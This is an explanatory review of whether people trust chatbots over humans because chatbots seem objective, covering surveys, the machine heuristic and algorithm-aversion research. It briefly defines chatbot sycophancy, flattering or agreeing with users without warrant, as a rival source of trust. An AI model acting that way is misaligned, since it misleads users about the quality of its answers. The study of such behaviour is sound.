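# Do people trust chatbots more than humans because chatbots seem objective?

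## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in conversation. The best known, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. People ask them about recipes and tax forms, and also about symptoms, elections and quarrels with a spouse, when they might otherwise have asked another person. Users' confidence in the answers is often explained by the idea that a machine has no agenda, such as winning an election or earning a commission. There is some evidence that users do trust chatbots. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports one round of the Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, in which 58% of participants said they trusted their chatbot to act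 in their best interests, compared with 28% for elected officials. These percentages alone don't show whether objectivity has anything to do with the gap.

The idea that people trust chatbots more than humans because chatbots seem objective joins three claims:

1. People see chatbots as more objective than human sources (the perception claim).
2. People trust chatbots more than human sources (the trust claim).
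3. People trust chatbots more because they see them as more objective (the causal claim).

A patient might think a chatbot is perfectly impartial but still trust a nurse more, because the patient also thinks the chatbot invents much of what it writes. In this case, the perception claim holds but the trust claim doesn't. A student might find a chatbot more neutral and more trustworthy than classmates, but trust it more only because it knows more chemistry. Both of those claims would then be true of the student, but the causal claim would be false. Perceived objectivity could also increase trust in chatbots while something else, such as worry about errors, reduces it by more, so that people still trust humans more.

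### Objectivity in the eye of the user

Perceived objectivity is how far people believe a source is neutral, unbiased and free of personal interest, whether or not it is. Actual neutrality is a property of the answers, and researchers have to establish it separately, for instance by comparing the answers with the evidence. People may see a slanted chatbot as neutral, or a fair judge as biased because they lost the case. So proof that a chatbot is politically slanted would not refute the claim that people see it as objective, and users' belief that it is neutral is not evidence that it is.

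Bias is also different from ignorance. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) give the example of a used-car salesman, who may be an expert on the cars' value but profits if buyers think they are worth more. They compare expertise with the slope of a regression line and bias with its intercept. If the salesman's estimate equals *a* + *b* × true value, *b* reflects how well his estimates track real differences between cars, and *a* is the amount that self-interest adds to each estimate. A buyer who knows roughly how large *a* is can subtract it and still learn a lot from the estimates.

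Bias is also different from dishonesty. A grandmother who sincerely thinks her grandson is the best violinist in the school is biased, but she isn't lying. *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* (Wallace, Wegener and Petty, 2020) distinguishes seeing a source as biased from seeing it as untrustworthy.

People may trust a chatbot because it seems unbiased, but also because of its apparent knowledge, honesty or goodwill. Goodwill can conflict with impartiality. Clients, for example, trust a defence lawyer partly because the lawyer is on their side. A survey question about acting "in your best interests" mainly measures perceived goodwill, and a respondent could say yes because the chatbot usually takes their side, which is close to the opposite of objectivity.

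### Trust, reliance and the choice of whom to ask

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The review places trust in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes, intentions and then behaviour. Perceived objectivity is a belief. Studies of chatbots usually measure trust as a belief too, by asking people to rate how reliable or well-intentioned a source is. Reliance is the behaviour at the end of the chain, which is how far people act on a source's advice or change their answer because of it, regardless of how much they say they trust it. Researchers often measure reliance by having participants answer a question, see the advice and answer again, then counting how often they switch.

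Whether people rely on a system depends on more than trust. Lee and See mention that confidence in one's own ability, workload or lack of time can keep people from using a system they trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system without trusting it highly.

Ratings of trust do not always match behaviour. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies of automation and found that, across people, trust and dependence correlate only weakly on average. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) tested an automated aid for judging colours and found that dependence on the aid rose and fell with its reliability while ratings of trust stayed flat. People may also rate a chatbot adviser as more trustworthy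 without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants rated a chatbot adviser as more trustworthy than a human one, but the two groups did not differ detectably in how much money they chose to give to charity.

A third thing to distinguish is whom people choose to ask, which depends on price, opening hours and embarrassment as well as trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who thought teaching assistants more credible than AI but turned to AI more, because it was always available and nobody would judge them. Eight interviews cannot show how common this pattern is, but they do show that it exists, so heavy use of chatbots doesn't necessarily mean that people trust them more.

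Whether reliance helps the user depends on calibration, the match between how much people rely on a source and how often it is right. (Lee and See use the word in a related sense, for the match between trust and a system's capabilities.) Raees and Papangelis distinguish over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). A person who accepts everything from a system that is right nine times in ten will do well on average but will also accept all of its errors.

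### Which humans?

Whether people trust chatbots more than humans depends on which humans, because people do not trust politicians, family doctors, journalists, friends and strangers equally. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports more trust in chatbots than in elected representatives, civil servants and faith leaders, but less than in family doctors and public research institutions. Someone could quote these results as evidence that people trust chatbots more than humans or that they trust them less.

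Testing whether apparent objectivity causes this trust also depends on which humans chatbots are compared with. A politician is often well informed but has an obvious interest in the answer. A friend may be loyal but know nothing about the subject, and readers disagree about which journalists are biased. If people trust chatbots more because chatbots seem to have no agenda, the difference in trust should be largest when the comparison is with people who have an obvious agenda, and smaller when it is with, say, a reference librarian. A difference of the same size for everyone would point to another cause, such as convenience or breadth of knowledge.

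In laboratory experiments, the human adviser is often a stranger. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, the advisers were other participants from the same online pool, with no special knowledge of charities. Such results provide little evidence of how a chatbot would compare with a trusted doctor.

### Three designs and one invented example

Researchers compare chatbots with people in three main ways. In a label experiment, they tell some participants that material came from an AI and others that comparable material, often the same text, came from a human. In a blind comparison, participants judge AI and human material without being told which is which. In an open comparison, participants deal with a real chatbot or a real person and know which it is.

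These designs can give opposite answers without any of them being wrong. Suppose a person and a chatbot each write some advice. Researchers show each piece under two labels, "written by a person" and "written by a chatbot", and ask readers to rate how much they trust it on a 7-point scale. The average scores below are invented.

| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 4.0 | 3.8 |
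| AI text | 5.0 | 4.8 |

An open comparison uses only the two cells in which the label is true. The AI text with an AI label scores 4.8 and the human text with a human label scores 4.0, a gap of 0.8. A label experiment keeps the text the same and compares the labels along a row. In either row, the AI label lowers trust by 0.2. A blind comparison has no label, so it is not strictly in the table, but if the missing label affects both texts equally, it will show the same gap as either column, 1.0 in favour of the AI text. The open result is the sum of the other two (1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8). From these four numbers, one newspaper could accurately report that people trust AI advice more than human advice, and another could accurately report that people trust advice less when they learn it comes from an AI.

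The "no agenda" explanation depends mostly on the label, because readers can credit a text with a machine's neutrality only if they believe a machine wrote it. Psychologists call this shortcut the machine heuristic. A label experiment therefore comes closest to testing the explanation, and in the invented example the result goes against it, even though the AI wins the open comparison. But a text can also seem objective because of how it reads, for instance because it is calm and gives the other side's reasons. This kind of perceived objectivity remains when the label is removed, so a label experiment on a fixed text cannot detect it.

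In the table, the invented label lowers both scores equally, but a real label may affect one text more than the other. The effect can also be large. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, describes a case in which the AI's messages lost their advantage once readers saw the source. Few studies fill all four cells of the table. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) does, because it crossed the true author of relationship advice, human or language model, with the author named on the label.

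Blind comparisons also have a weakness, because readers can guess which text came from a computer. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants first rated pairs of moral arguments without labels and only afterwards tried to pick out the computer's. About 80% of them were right more than half the time. If readers already suspect a source while they are rating, that suspicion can affect their ratings as a label would.

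Open comparisons most closely resemble ordinary life, but they are the hardest to interpret because a chatbot and a person differ in speed, length of answers, knowledge, patience and willingness to agree. Any of these differences may explain a preference for the chatbot.

### How large an effect is, and what produces it

Whether a gap of 0.8 points is large depends on how much individual readers differ. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual scores. If that spread is 1.6 points in the invented example, the open comparison gives d = 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5. When scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the chance that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At d = 0.5 this happens about 64 times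 in 100. The label effect of 0.2 points gives d = 0.125, or about 54 times in 100, only slightly more than the 50 expected if the label had no effect.

Translating the effect size into a comparison between individuals is useful because *Putting scientific results in perspective* (Kim, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) found that readers who see only a difference between averages can greatly overestimate how much a treatment does for an individual. With d = 0.5, people trust the chatbot more on average, but if we randomly pair a reader of the chatbot's advice with a reader of the human's advice, the reader of the human's advice is more trusting in over a third of pairs.

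The causal claim treats perceived objectivity as a mediator between source and trust, meaning a factor through which a cause is thought to produce its effect. According to the claim, learning that the adviser is a chatbot makes it seem more objective, which makes people trust it more. If the AI label raises perceived objectivity by 0.5 points, and each point of perceived objectivity raises trust by 0.4 points, the label adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points of trust through objectivity. Since the label lowers trust by 0.2 points overall, other things that readers associate with AI must lower it by 0.4. A negative overall effect therefore does not by itself show that perceived objectivity fails to increase trust.

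Researchers usually test whether perceived objectivity is a mediator by having participants rate both objectivity and trust, then calculating how much of the source's effect on trust the objectivity ratings account for. This method can mislead because people who like an adviser may rate it highly on everything, in which case trust produces the perceived objectivity. The wording of the scales can add to the problem. The trustworthiness scale of Maier and colleagues includes an item on whether the adviser had motives in the participant's best interest, which is close to a question about whether the adviser had an agenda. Their rationality scale combines being objective with being logical, although an adviser can be logical and still be biased. A stronger test would change perceived objectivity directly, for example by telling half the participants that an advertiser pays for the chatbot's recommendations.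 This might also make the chatbot seem dishonest, so a careful experimenter would measure both perceived honesty and perceived objectivity.

A moderator makes an effect stronger or weaker. If people trust chatbots much more than human advisers on tax law but no more on grief, the topic is a moderator. The reader's politics might be another, if people who think journalists are biased trust chatbots the most.

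People may trust a chatbot because it tells them they are right, rather than because it seems objective. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user even when this is unwarranted. Researchers still dispute its exact limits, but under the definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), warmth, politeness and genuine agreement are not sycophantic on their own.

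## Theories of why a machine might seem more objective than a person

Few people have the time or means to check a chatbot for bias, so those who think it neutral may be relying on what they already believe about machines. The best-known theory of how such beliefs affect trust comes from the media psychologist S. Shyam Sundar. In *The MAIN Model*, Sundar (2008) examined how people decide what to believe online, where a story may pass from a wire service to a newspaper's website, then to a newsgroup and finally into a friend's email. Readers can't check every source in that chain, so they use mental shortcuts.

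### From cue to judgement

In Sundar's model, a judgement of credibility begins with a cue, which is anything in the medium that can bring a rule of thumb, or heuristic, to mind. People then use the heuristic to estimate the content's quality. For example, a long message can bring to mind the rule that length implies strength, and readers may think the argument is strong without having weighed it. Sundar grouped cues by the four features of digital media that supply them, whose initials spell MAIN: modality (text, sound or video), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability.

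The machine heuristic starts from a cue about agency. Applied to a chatbot, it has three steps:

1. A label or a mechanical-looking interface tells the user that the source is a machine.
2. The user calls up a stereotype of machines as precise, unbiased and free of motives.
3. The user transfers these traits to the content and concludes that this particular answer is precise and unbiased.

Drawing on earlier research, Sundar gave three conditions for using any heuristic. The person must notice the cue when making the judgement, and the heuristic must come easily to mind and be relevant. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a tax plan's figures are correct could meet all three. Someone who asks for a birthday poem would not meet the third, because the poem doesn't need to be impartial.

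According to Sundar, people usually apply such rules without noticing and can then say only that the message felt credible. This makes the theory hard to test by asking users why they trust a chatbot. They may have applied the machine heuristic without mentioning neutrality, or they may mention neutrality as a reason they thought of afterwards.

Sundar's 2008 evidence came from an experiment on online news. Participants read identical stories, which the researchers said had been chosen by news editors, the computer, other users or the participants themselves. Participants rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had. Sundar suggested that readers probably assumed a machine would choose without ideological bias. But this explanation came after the result, and readers can rate a story higher in quality without thinking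 it was chosen more objectively. Other users, rather than the computer, were the favourite source, which Sundar attributed to a different shortcut, the bandwagon heuristic (if others like a story, it must be good).

Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, came closer to testing the theory by measuring how strongly people believed that machines are secure and trustworthy. Their 160 participants booked a flight through a chat agent, either human or machine, which then asked for their credit card details. Participants were more willing to give them to the machine, and those who held the belief strongly were more willing to do so than those who held it weakly. The belief made no difference to how people treated the human agent. The theory predicts this pattern, because a stereotype about machines should affect only how people respond to machines.

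The experiment falls short of showing that people think chatbots have no agenda. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* explains that participants only stated what they intended to do. The belief in question was also largely about safety. The article suggests that people may think machines do not gossip or have illegal plans for their data. Someone could trust a machine with a card number for this reason and still doubt its opinion of a president. Sundar also warned in the article that the people who build and run a machine may have the motives that users do not expect of the machine.

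Later work on measuring the machine heuristic shows that it combines several beliefs. In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) developed a seven-item scale from three surveys with 1,129 participants in total. They found six groups of words that people use for machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Only "fair" is close to objectivity. "Expert" and "efficient" describe competence, so someone could score high by thinking that machines are very good at their work, without having any view on whether they are neutral. If an experiment finds that high scorers trust AI more, it would therefore need a separate measure of objectivity to show which part of the stereotype produced that trust.

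### The negative machine heuristic

Stereotypes about machines can also lower trust. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2024) distinguish two machine heuristics. The positive one is the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, and the negative one is the belief that machines cannot make nuanced subjective judgements. The same cue can trigger either belief. A reader who learns that software removed a post may think that it applied the rules evenly, or that it failed to recognize a joke.

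Which heuristic people rely on should depend first on the task. Sundar expected the machine heuristic to add credibility in selecting news, where people may suspect a human editor of taking sides. For social and emotional matters, he expected social presence, the feeling of dealing with somebody rather than something, to add more credibility. On this view, a machine should have the advantage where human discretion looks like a source of bias, as with a parking fine. It should be at a disadvantage where discretion looks necessary, as with a custody dispute, even though both require a fair decision.

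Whether a machine seems objective should also depend on the user. In a study of content moderation (deciding which online posts to flag or remove), Molina and Sundar found that trust in other people, fear of AI, experience with technology and political ideology predicted which heuristic a person would apply. In their earlier experiment, *When AI moderates online content* (2022), 676 participants judged how posts had been classified for hate speech and suicidal thoughts. On average, they trusted AI moderation as much as human moderation, but their trust depended on which heuristic the mention of AI triggered. Average trust can therefore be the same for an AI label and a human label even when some readers trust the AI more and others trust it less.

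Having two heuristics makes the theory more realistic but harder to disprove, because a researcher can attribute any rise in trust to the positive heuristic and any fall to the negative one. The theory could be proved wrong only if researchers say beforehand which tasks or people should favour the machine, or measure the beliefs separately from the resulting trust.

### Reason, feeling and self-interest

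There is good evidence that people hold at least part of the stereotype. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026) asked 100 participants to rate either a typical person or an AI on a scale from 1 (decides by feeling) to 9 (decides by reason). The average was 8.35 for AI and 4.33 for a person. On that scale, a higher rating for reason meant a lower one for feeling, so in a second study 101 participants rated the two separately. They still thought AI relied more on reason and people more on feeling.

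A third study tested whether the belief changes behaviour. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Every participant received an offer of 10 cents out of a dollar. Of those who thought the proposer was an AI, 49.2% accepted, compared with 37.5% of those who thought it was human. In a statistical analysis, beliefs about whether the proposer used reason or feeling accounted for this difference.

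However, participants reported those beliefs after making their choice, so they may have adjusted the beliefs to fit it. Vijayakumar and colleagues also acknowledge that people may expect less fairness from an AI, or blame it less. The stereotype was weaker in the game than when people judged AI in the abstract. On an index from −8 (all reason) to +8 (all feeling), AI averaged −5.78 in the second study but −1.27 in the game, although the questions differed somewhat.

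A machine can be rational without being impartial. A proposer that keeps 90 cents, for example, is acting rationally but in its own interest. Vijayakumar and colleagues point out that in a game that rewards cooperation, people might trust an AI less than a person if they expect the AI to maximise its own gain. The belief that machines reason without feeling therefore supports the "no agenda" explanation only if people also believe that machines have no interests of their own.

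### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Before chatbots became common, most research concerned algorithms that made forecasts or recommendations. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), a paper that helped shape the debate, participants chose whether to tie their pay to the future forecasts of a statistical algorithm or of a human. Participants who had seen the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. People also lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in the human after the same mistake.

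The stereotype that machines are precise could make trust in them easier to lose. People who expect a machine to be nearly perfect will revise their opinion of it more after its first error than people who expect errors from everyone. If so, the machine heuristic raises trust mainly at the start, and a test of first impressions would find more trust than a test after a week of use.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the reverse in six experiments on taking advice. A common measure in such research is weight on advice:

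weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone first guesses that a photograph shows 100 people, hears the advice "200" and changes the guess to 150, the weight is 50 / 100 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely.

In experiments by Logg and colleagues, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, whether they were making numerical estimates about an image or forecasting songs' popularity or romantic attraction. The effect weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professional forecasters, who relied less on the algorithm than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

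The two papers are compatible if people favour an algorithm because of its reputation until they see it fail. The comparison also matters, because people may prefer an algorithm's judgment to a stranger's and still prefer their own to both. Neither result provides much evidence about objectivity. A person guessing how popular a song will become usually has no stake in the answer, so people who follow the algorithm more closely may just think it has more data.

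In a 2019 paper on task-dependent algorithm aversion, Castelo and colleagues treated objectivity as a property of the task. People rely more on algorithms for tasks that seem objective, and the researchers suggested that presenting a task as more objective can increase that reliance. Vijayakumar and colleagues summarise this as people expecting AI to succeed more at objective tasks than at subjective ones. This fits the two machine heuristics well, but it does not show that people see the adviser as unbiased, because someone may trust a calculator with arithmetic without considering whether it is neutral. The forecasts of romantic attraction in Logg and colleagues' research are also hard to explain this way, since attraction is highly subjective.

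### What the meta-analyses add

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to reconcile the conflicting findings by combining 442 effect sizes from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI to humans only if they think that AI is more capable at the task and that the task does not require personal treatment. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives examples. People tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. They resist it for recommending films or diagnosing skin cancer, where AI can match or beat humans but people want someone to consider their individual case.

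When both conditions held, people favoured AI, with an average effect of d = 0.27. Otherwise, they preferred humans, with an average effect of d = −0.50. If we picked one person judging the AI and one judging a human at random, the person judging the AI would give the higher score about 58% of the time in the first case and about 36% in the second.

The preference for AI was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms, and stronger when studies measured attitudes rather than behaviour. It was also stronger in studies that showed each participant only one source and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion to AI was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. The difference between attitudes and behaviour is another sign that ratings of trust may overstate how much people rely on AI.

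Results also vary a lot around these averages. With eight outliers removed, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* estimates that 80% of comparable studies in the group most favourable to AI would find effects between −0.14 and 0.67. Some studies should therefore find a preference for humans even where both conditions hold.

The supplement also reports results for 93 kinds of decision, which thirteen coders rated by how much logical reasoning and how much emotion they involved. The average effect was −0.17 for decisions with much reasoning and little emotion, and 0.03 for decisions with little reasoning and much emotion. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance. This does not refute Castelo and colleagues, because an analytical task is not quite the same as an objective one, but the studies as a whole do not show that people prefer machines for logical decisions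 and humans for emotional ones.

Neither of the framework's two conditions mentions bias. Coders, not participants, rated how capable AI seemed in each context, so the analysis can show for which tasks people prefer AI but not what the participants were thinking. Impartiality may even be a disadvantage in this framework, because a machine that applies one rule to everybody looks fair but also unable to treat anyone as an individual.

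The review's age is also an important limit, because the newest papers it lists are from 2022 and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21), which came close to zero in the most recent years. Effects were also smaller in more realistic studies. The two reviews disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative reactions to AI with a physical body, whereas Qin and colleagues found that robots strengthened the preference for AI. Because of this disagreement, neither review is a safe guide to chatbots, which have no body but talk like people.

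### Rival explanations

At least four other explanations could account for trust in chatbots without making perceived objectivity the main cause.

The simplest theory is perceived competence, meaning that people may trust a chatbot because they think it knows more than the person they could otherwise ask. Capability is one of Qin and colleagues' two conditions, and *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 effect sizes covering more than 119,000 people, also lists it among the key AI characteristics that explain acceptance. If this theory is right, chatbots should have the largest trust advantage over people who know little about the subject, whether or not those people have an agenda.

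People might trust long, fluent answers no matter who wrote them. Sundar's rule that length implies strength doesn't depend on any belief about machines. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that dense information, politeness and confidence could make chatbots persuasive, and that researchers should test these features. Such features may also make an answer seem objective, but in that case the impression comes from the answer's style rather than its source.

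Ballot and colleagues argue that people worry less about being judged by a computer, so a correction from a machine may threaten their pride less. Their own experiment went against this prediction. Fear of judgment explains whom people choose to ask better than why they trust the answer, as with the graduate students who turned to AI but thought teaching assistants more credible. Still, people who describe their problem more frankly to a machine may also get better advice.

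Finally, people may trust machines because they have stopped trusting other people. Molina and Sundar found that users who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive towards machines. This explanation overlaps with the machine heuristic. If people distrust politicians for being self-serving and prefer a chatbot because they think it cannot be, they still trust it because it seems objective. Distrust of people is a separate explanation only when it is broader, for instance when someone thinks people are careless or incompetent and would welcome almost any alternative.

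The table gives what each explanation implies for the three designs, on the assumption that readers in a blind comparison cannot guess the source.

| Explanation | Label experiment | Blind comparison | Open comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive machine heuristic | AI label raises trust, mainly among believers in the heuristic | No advantage from the heuristic | Chatbot gains most against people with an agenda |
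| Negative machine heuristic | AI label lowers trust on matters of judgement | No disadvantage from the heuristic | Chatbot loses most on personal or emotional matters |
| Perceived competence | AI label raises trust where AI has a reputation for skill | AI text gains only if it shows more knowledge | Chatbot gains most against people who know little |
| Long, fluent answers | Label makes no difference | AI text gains, but less at equal length and style | Chatbot gains, but less at equal length and style |
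| No fear of being judged | Little effect on readers, more when people must reveal something | No effect on readers | Chatbot gains most on embarrassing topics |
| Displaced distrust | AI label raises trust among people who distrust humans | No advantage from distrust | Chatbot gains most among people who distrust humans |

Three of these explanations predict that an AI label can raise trust, so an experiment in which the label raises trust would not by itself establish the machine heuristic. If the label does not raise trust, the heuristic may still be operating but be outweighed by other associations with AI. The clearest evidence against a large role for the heuristic would be a finding that the label does not raise perceived objectivity.

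More than one explanation can apply to the same person. A user might turn to a chatbot out of embarrassment, believe the answer because it is detailed, and later tell a friend that the chatbot has no reason to lie.

### From news recommenders to chatbots

Ballot and colleagues also question whether the machine heuristic applies to chatbots. The early evidence for it came from computers that selected news, and chatbots differ greatly in what they do and how people use them. A program that selects articles leaves the writing to humans, and people can easily imagine it choosing by a fixed rule, without caring about the contents. A chatbot writes the article itself, chooses what to emphasize and replies when the reader objects. Someone who thinks software is impartial when it selects news might therefore not think the same of a chatbot that makes arguments.

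Sundar's own theory gives another reason for doubt. He expected a human-like interface to weaken the machine heuristic, because language, voice and personality are cues for social presence. Chatbots use language in every reply, and often have a voice and personality too. In 2008, Sundar used Ramona, a chatbot that had won users' trust, as an example of social presence. Users might likewise trust a friendly modern chatbot because it seems less like a machine, without necessarily thinking it objective.

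Ballot and colleagues suggest that disappointing experiences with chatbots, negative news coverage and awareness that chatbots can err or manipulate may have changed what the word "AI" brings to mind. They ask whether users still apply the old heuristic or have developed new ones specific to language models. If the stereotype has changed, sound experiments from 2019 and 2026 could give opposite results.

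The objection has limits, because the evidence for the machine heuristic includes Sundar and Kim's flight-booking experiment, which used a chat agent, as well as studies of news selection. Giving a chat agent a card number is still very different from accepting its argument. But people could also apply a belief about machines in general to a new kind of machine.

Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, tested the machine heuristic with tweets rather than conversations. They showed 233 participants an accurate or inaccurate tweet from the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. In the full sample, the type of profile had no significant effect on ratings of credibility, objectivity, bias or accuracy. People who endorsed the machine heuristic more strongly did rate the source as more objective and less biased, but largely regardless of whether the profile was human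 or AI. Only strong believers in the heuristic rated the two profiles differently, in an analysis that the researchers added afterwards.

In Sundar and Kim's experiment, by contrast, belief in the heuristic did not affect how people treated the human. Jung and colleagues favour the interpretation that, in the newer result, readers still notice whether a source is human or AI but no longer change their evaluation much because of it. Alternatively, the questionnaire may partly measure a general readiness to believe sources. If so, high scores would accompany trust in chatbots without explaining why anyone prefers them to people.

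## Surveys that ask whom people trust

Experiments on the machine heuristic usually compare a machine with one kind of human, such as a flight agent or a journalist. In a survey, the same person can rate chatbots, politicians, doctors and clergy, so researchers can see where chatbots rank among them. In some polls, most people say they trust their chatbot, while in others only about a fifth say they usually trust what AI tells them. Both results can be accurate, because the pollsters asked different people about different things.

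### Where chatbots rank in Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* combines seven rounds of the project's surveys, with more than 6,000 participants from 70 countries. Chatbots ranked above corporations, politicians, civil servants and faith leaders for trust, and only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher. Overall, 55% of participants trusted chatbots, and about 34% trusted the companies that make them.

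For *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project asked participants how far they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, and used the same wording to ask about faith and community leaders. The share who trusted chatbots was about 12 percentage points higher than the share who trusted these leaders, and the share who distrusted chatbots was about 13 points lower than the share who distrusted the leaders.

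Participants answered a differently worded question about AI companies, rating how far they trusted the companies to do what is right. The gap between 55% and 34% therefore reflects both the difference between chatbots and companies and the difference in wording. For example, a translator might think that a chatbot serves her well but that the company behind it was wrong to train it on her work.

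Other polls also find little trust in the people behind AI. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* describes a survey in which 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 said whether they trusted each of nine industry figures to act responsibly on AI. Distrust ranged from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir.

Trust in a chatbot but not its maker complicates the "no agenda" explanation, because a company's commercial interests could affect its chatbot's answers. The percentages are consistent with two possibilities. People who trust only the chatbot may not have made this connection, in which case they may well see the chatbot as neutral. Or they may have noticed the company's interests and decided that the chatbot is useful anyway.

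### The two versions of the 58% figure

The 58% figure from Global Dialogues has been reported in two ways. In its Index, the Collective Intelligence Project reports that 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives, a comparison made by each person. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that 58% trust chatbots and 28% trust elected officials, which are two separate shares of the sample.

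The separate shares are very probably correct. The project describes asking participants how much they trust chatbots, in a question that doesn't mention politicians. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) also gives separate figures, 58% for chatbots and 30% for representatives. The Index's version could also be right only if, by coincidence, the share of people who trust chatbots more than politicians were also 58%. More likely, someone shortened "58% trust chatbots, which is more than trust their representatives" and changed its meaning.

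The difference matters because two separate shares don't show how many people trust chatbots more than officials. If everyone who trusts officials also trusts chatbots, then 58 − 28 = 30% of people trust chatbots but not officials. If nobody trusts both, the figure is 58%. People who trust both, or neither, may also trust one more than the other, so the share who trust chatbots more could be well below 58%, or above it.

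The 58% figure is also at the high end of the project's own results, so "about half" is a safer summary. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* pools three rounds from March, May and August 2025 and reports that 50% of respondents trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests. If the 58% comes from the May round, as Tech and Social Cohesion reports, the other two rounds must have averaged about 46%. With about 1,000 people in each round, chance alone would rarely produce a 12-point difference, so the samples, opinions or ways of counting answers probably differed too.

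Participants directly compared AI with humans on one question, which was whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Either 37% or 38% agreed, depending on the summary. The Collective Intelligence Project presents this as something "the global public consistently reported", although most participants did not agree. The question is also about the quality of decisions, so someone could agree because they think politicians are incompetent rather than biased.

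### Who would weigh a person's interests more fairly

A question about fairness would come closer to measuring perceived objectivity. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* reports that the Collective Intelligence Project asked respondents whether an AI system or a person would weigh their interests more fairly in a decision affecting their daily life. Almost 40% chose AI, about 31% chose a person, and roughly 29% chose neither.

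This result needs more caution than the ranking. The project's own summaries of the Index do not include the question, and CleanTechnica's article relies partly on reporting by Bloomberg. The article also describes the answers first as a view about fairness, then as trusting an AI agent more, and finally as preferring a person's advice, which are three different opinions. Without the question's original wording, the result is at best a hint that more people expect fairness from AI than from an unspecified person.

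Even people who expect AI to be fair may not want it to decide. In the same article, CleanTechnica reports that almost half of respondents would like AI to help them with decisions about local services such as taxes, permits or licences, but only 3.7% were willing to let it make the choice.

In the article, the "no agenda" explanation comes from academics rather than respondents. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, said that chatbots can seem neutral and objective, while politicians often appear distant, unresponsive and self-interested. He added that chatbots are always available, patient and focused on one user. Hasan Aljabbouli, a computer scientist at the same university, listed perceived impartiality among several "potential drivers", along with declining trust in governments and clear explanations. These are reasonable guesses about why participants answered as they did,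 but the survey did not test them.

### How representative the participants are

The project describes its participants as a representative sample of the globe. They come from Prolific, a company that recruits people online for paid studies, and take part in half-hour sessions in seven languages. Banks says Prolific sets regional quotas by population, so a region with 8.5% of the world's people supplies 8.5% of the sample. Where participants are hard to find, people from any country in the region can join, first come, first served.

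Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, a paper from within the Collective Intelligence Project, measured how well this works. The index compares the share of the sample in each demographic group (*p*) with that group's share of the world population (*q*):

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

A score of 1 is a perfect match. If a sample were 70% male and 30% female and the population were evenly divided, the score would be 1 − ½ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.8, because 20% of the sample would have to be female instead of male to match the population.

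Global Dialogues scores 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continents, but only 0.34 when the groups combine country, gender and age. No survey of 1,000 people could score perfectly across these 2,699 combined groups, but the best achievable score in Hadfield's simulations was about 0.79. Researchers can correct for the mismatch by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups, but this makes the results less precise. On average, a weighted round of about 1,075 participants gives only as much information as a random sample of 189. Weighting by country and type of area leaves the equivalent of about 96, because so few participants are rural.

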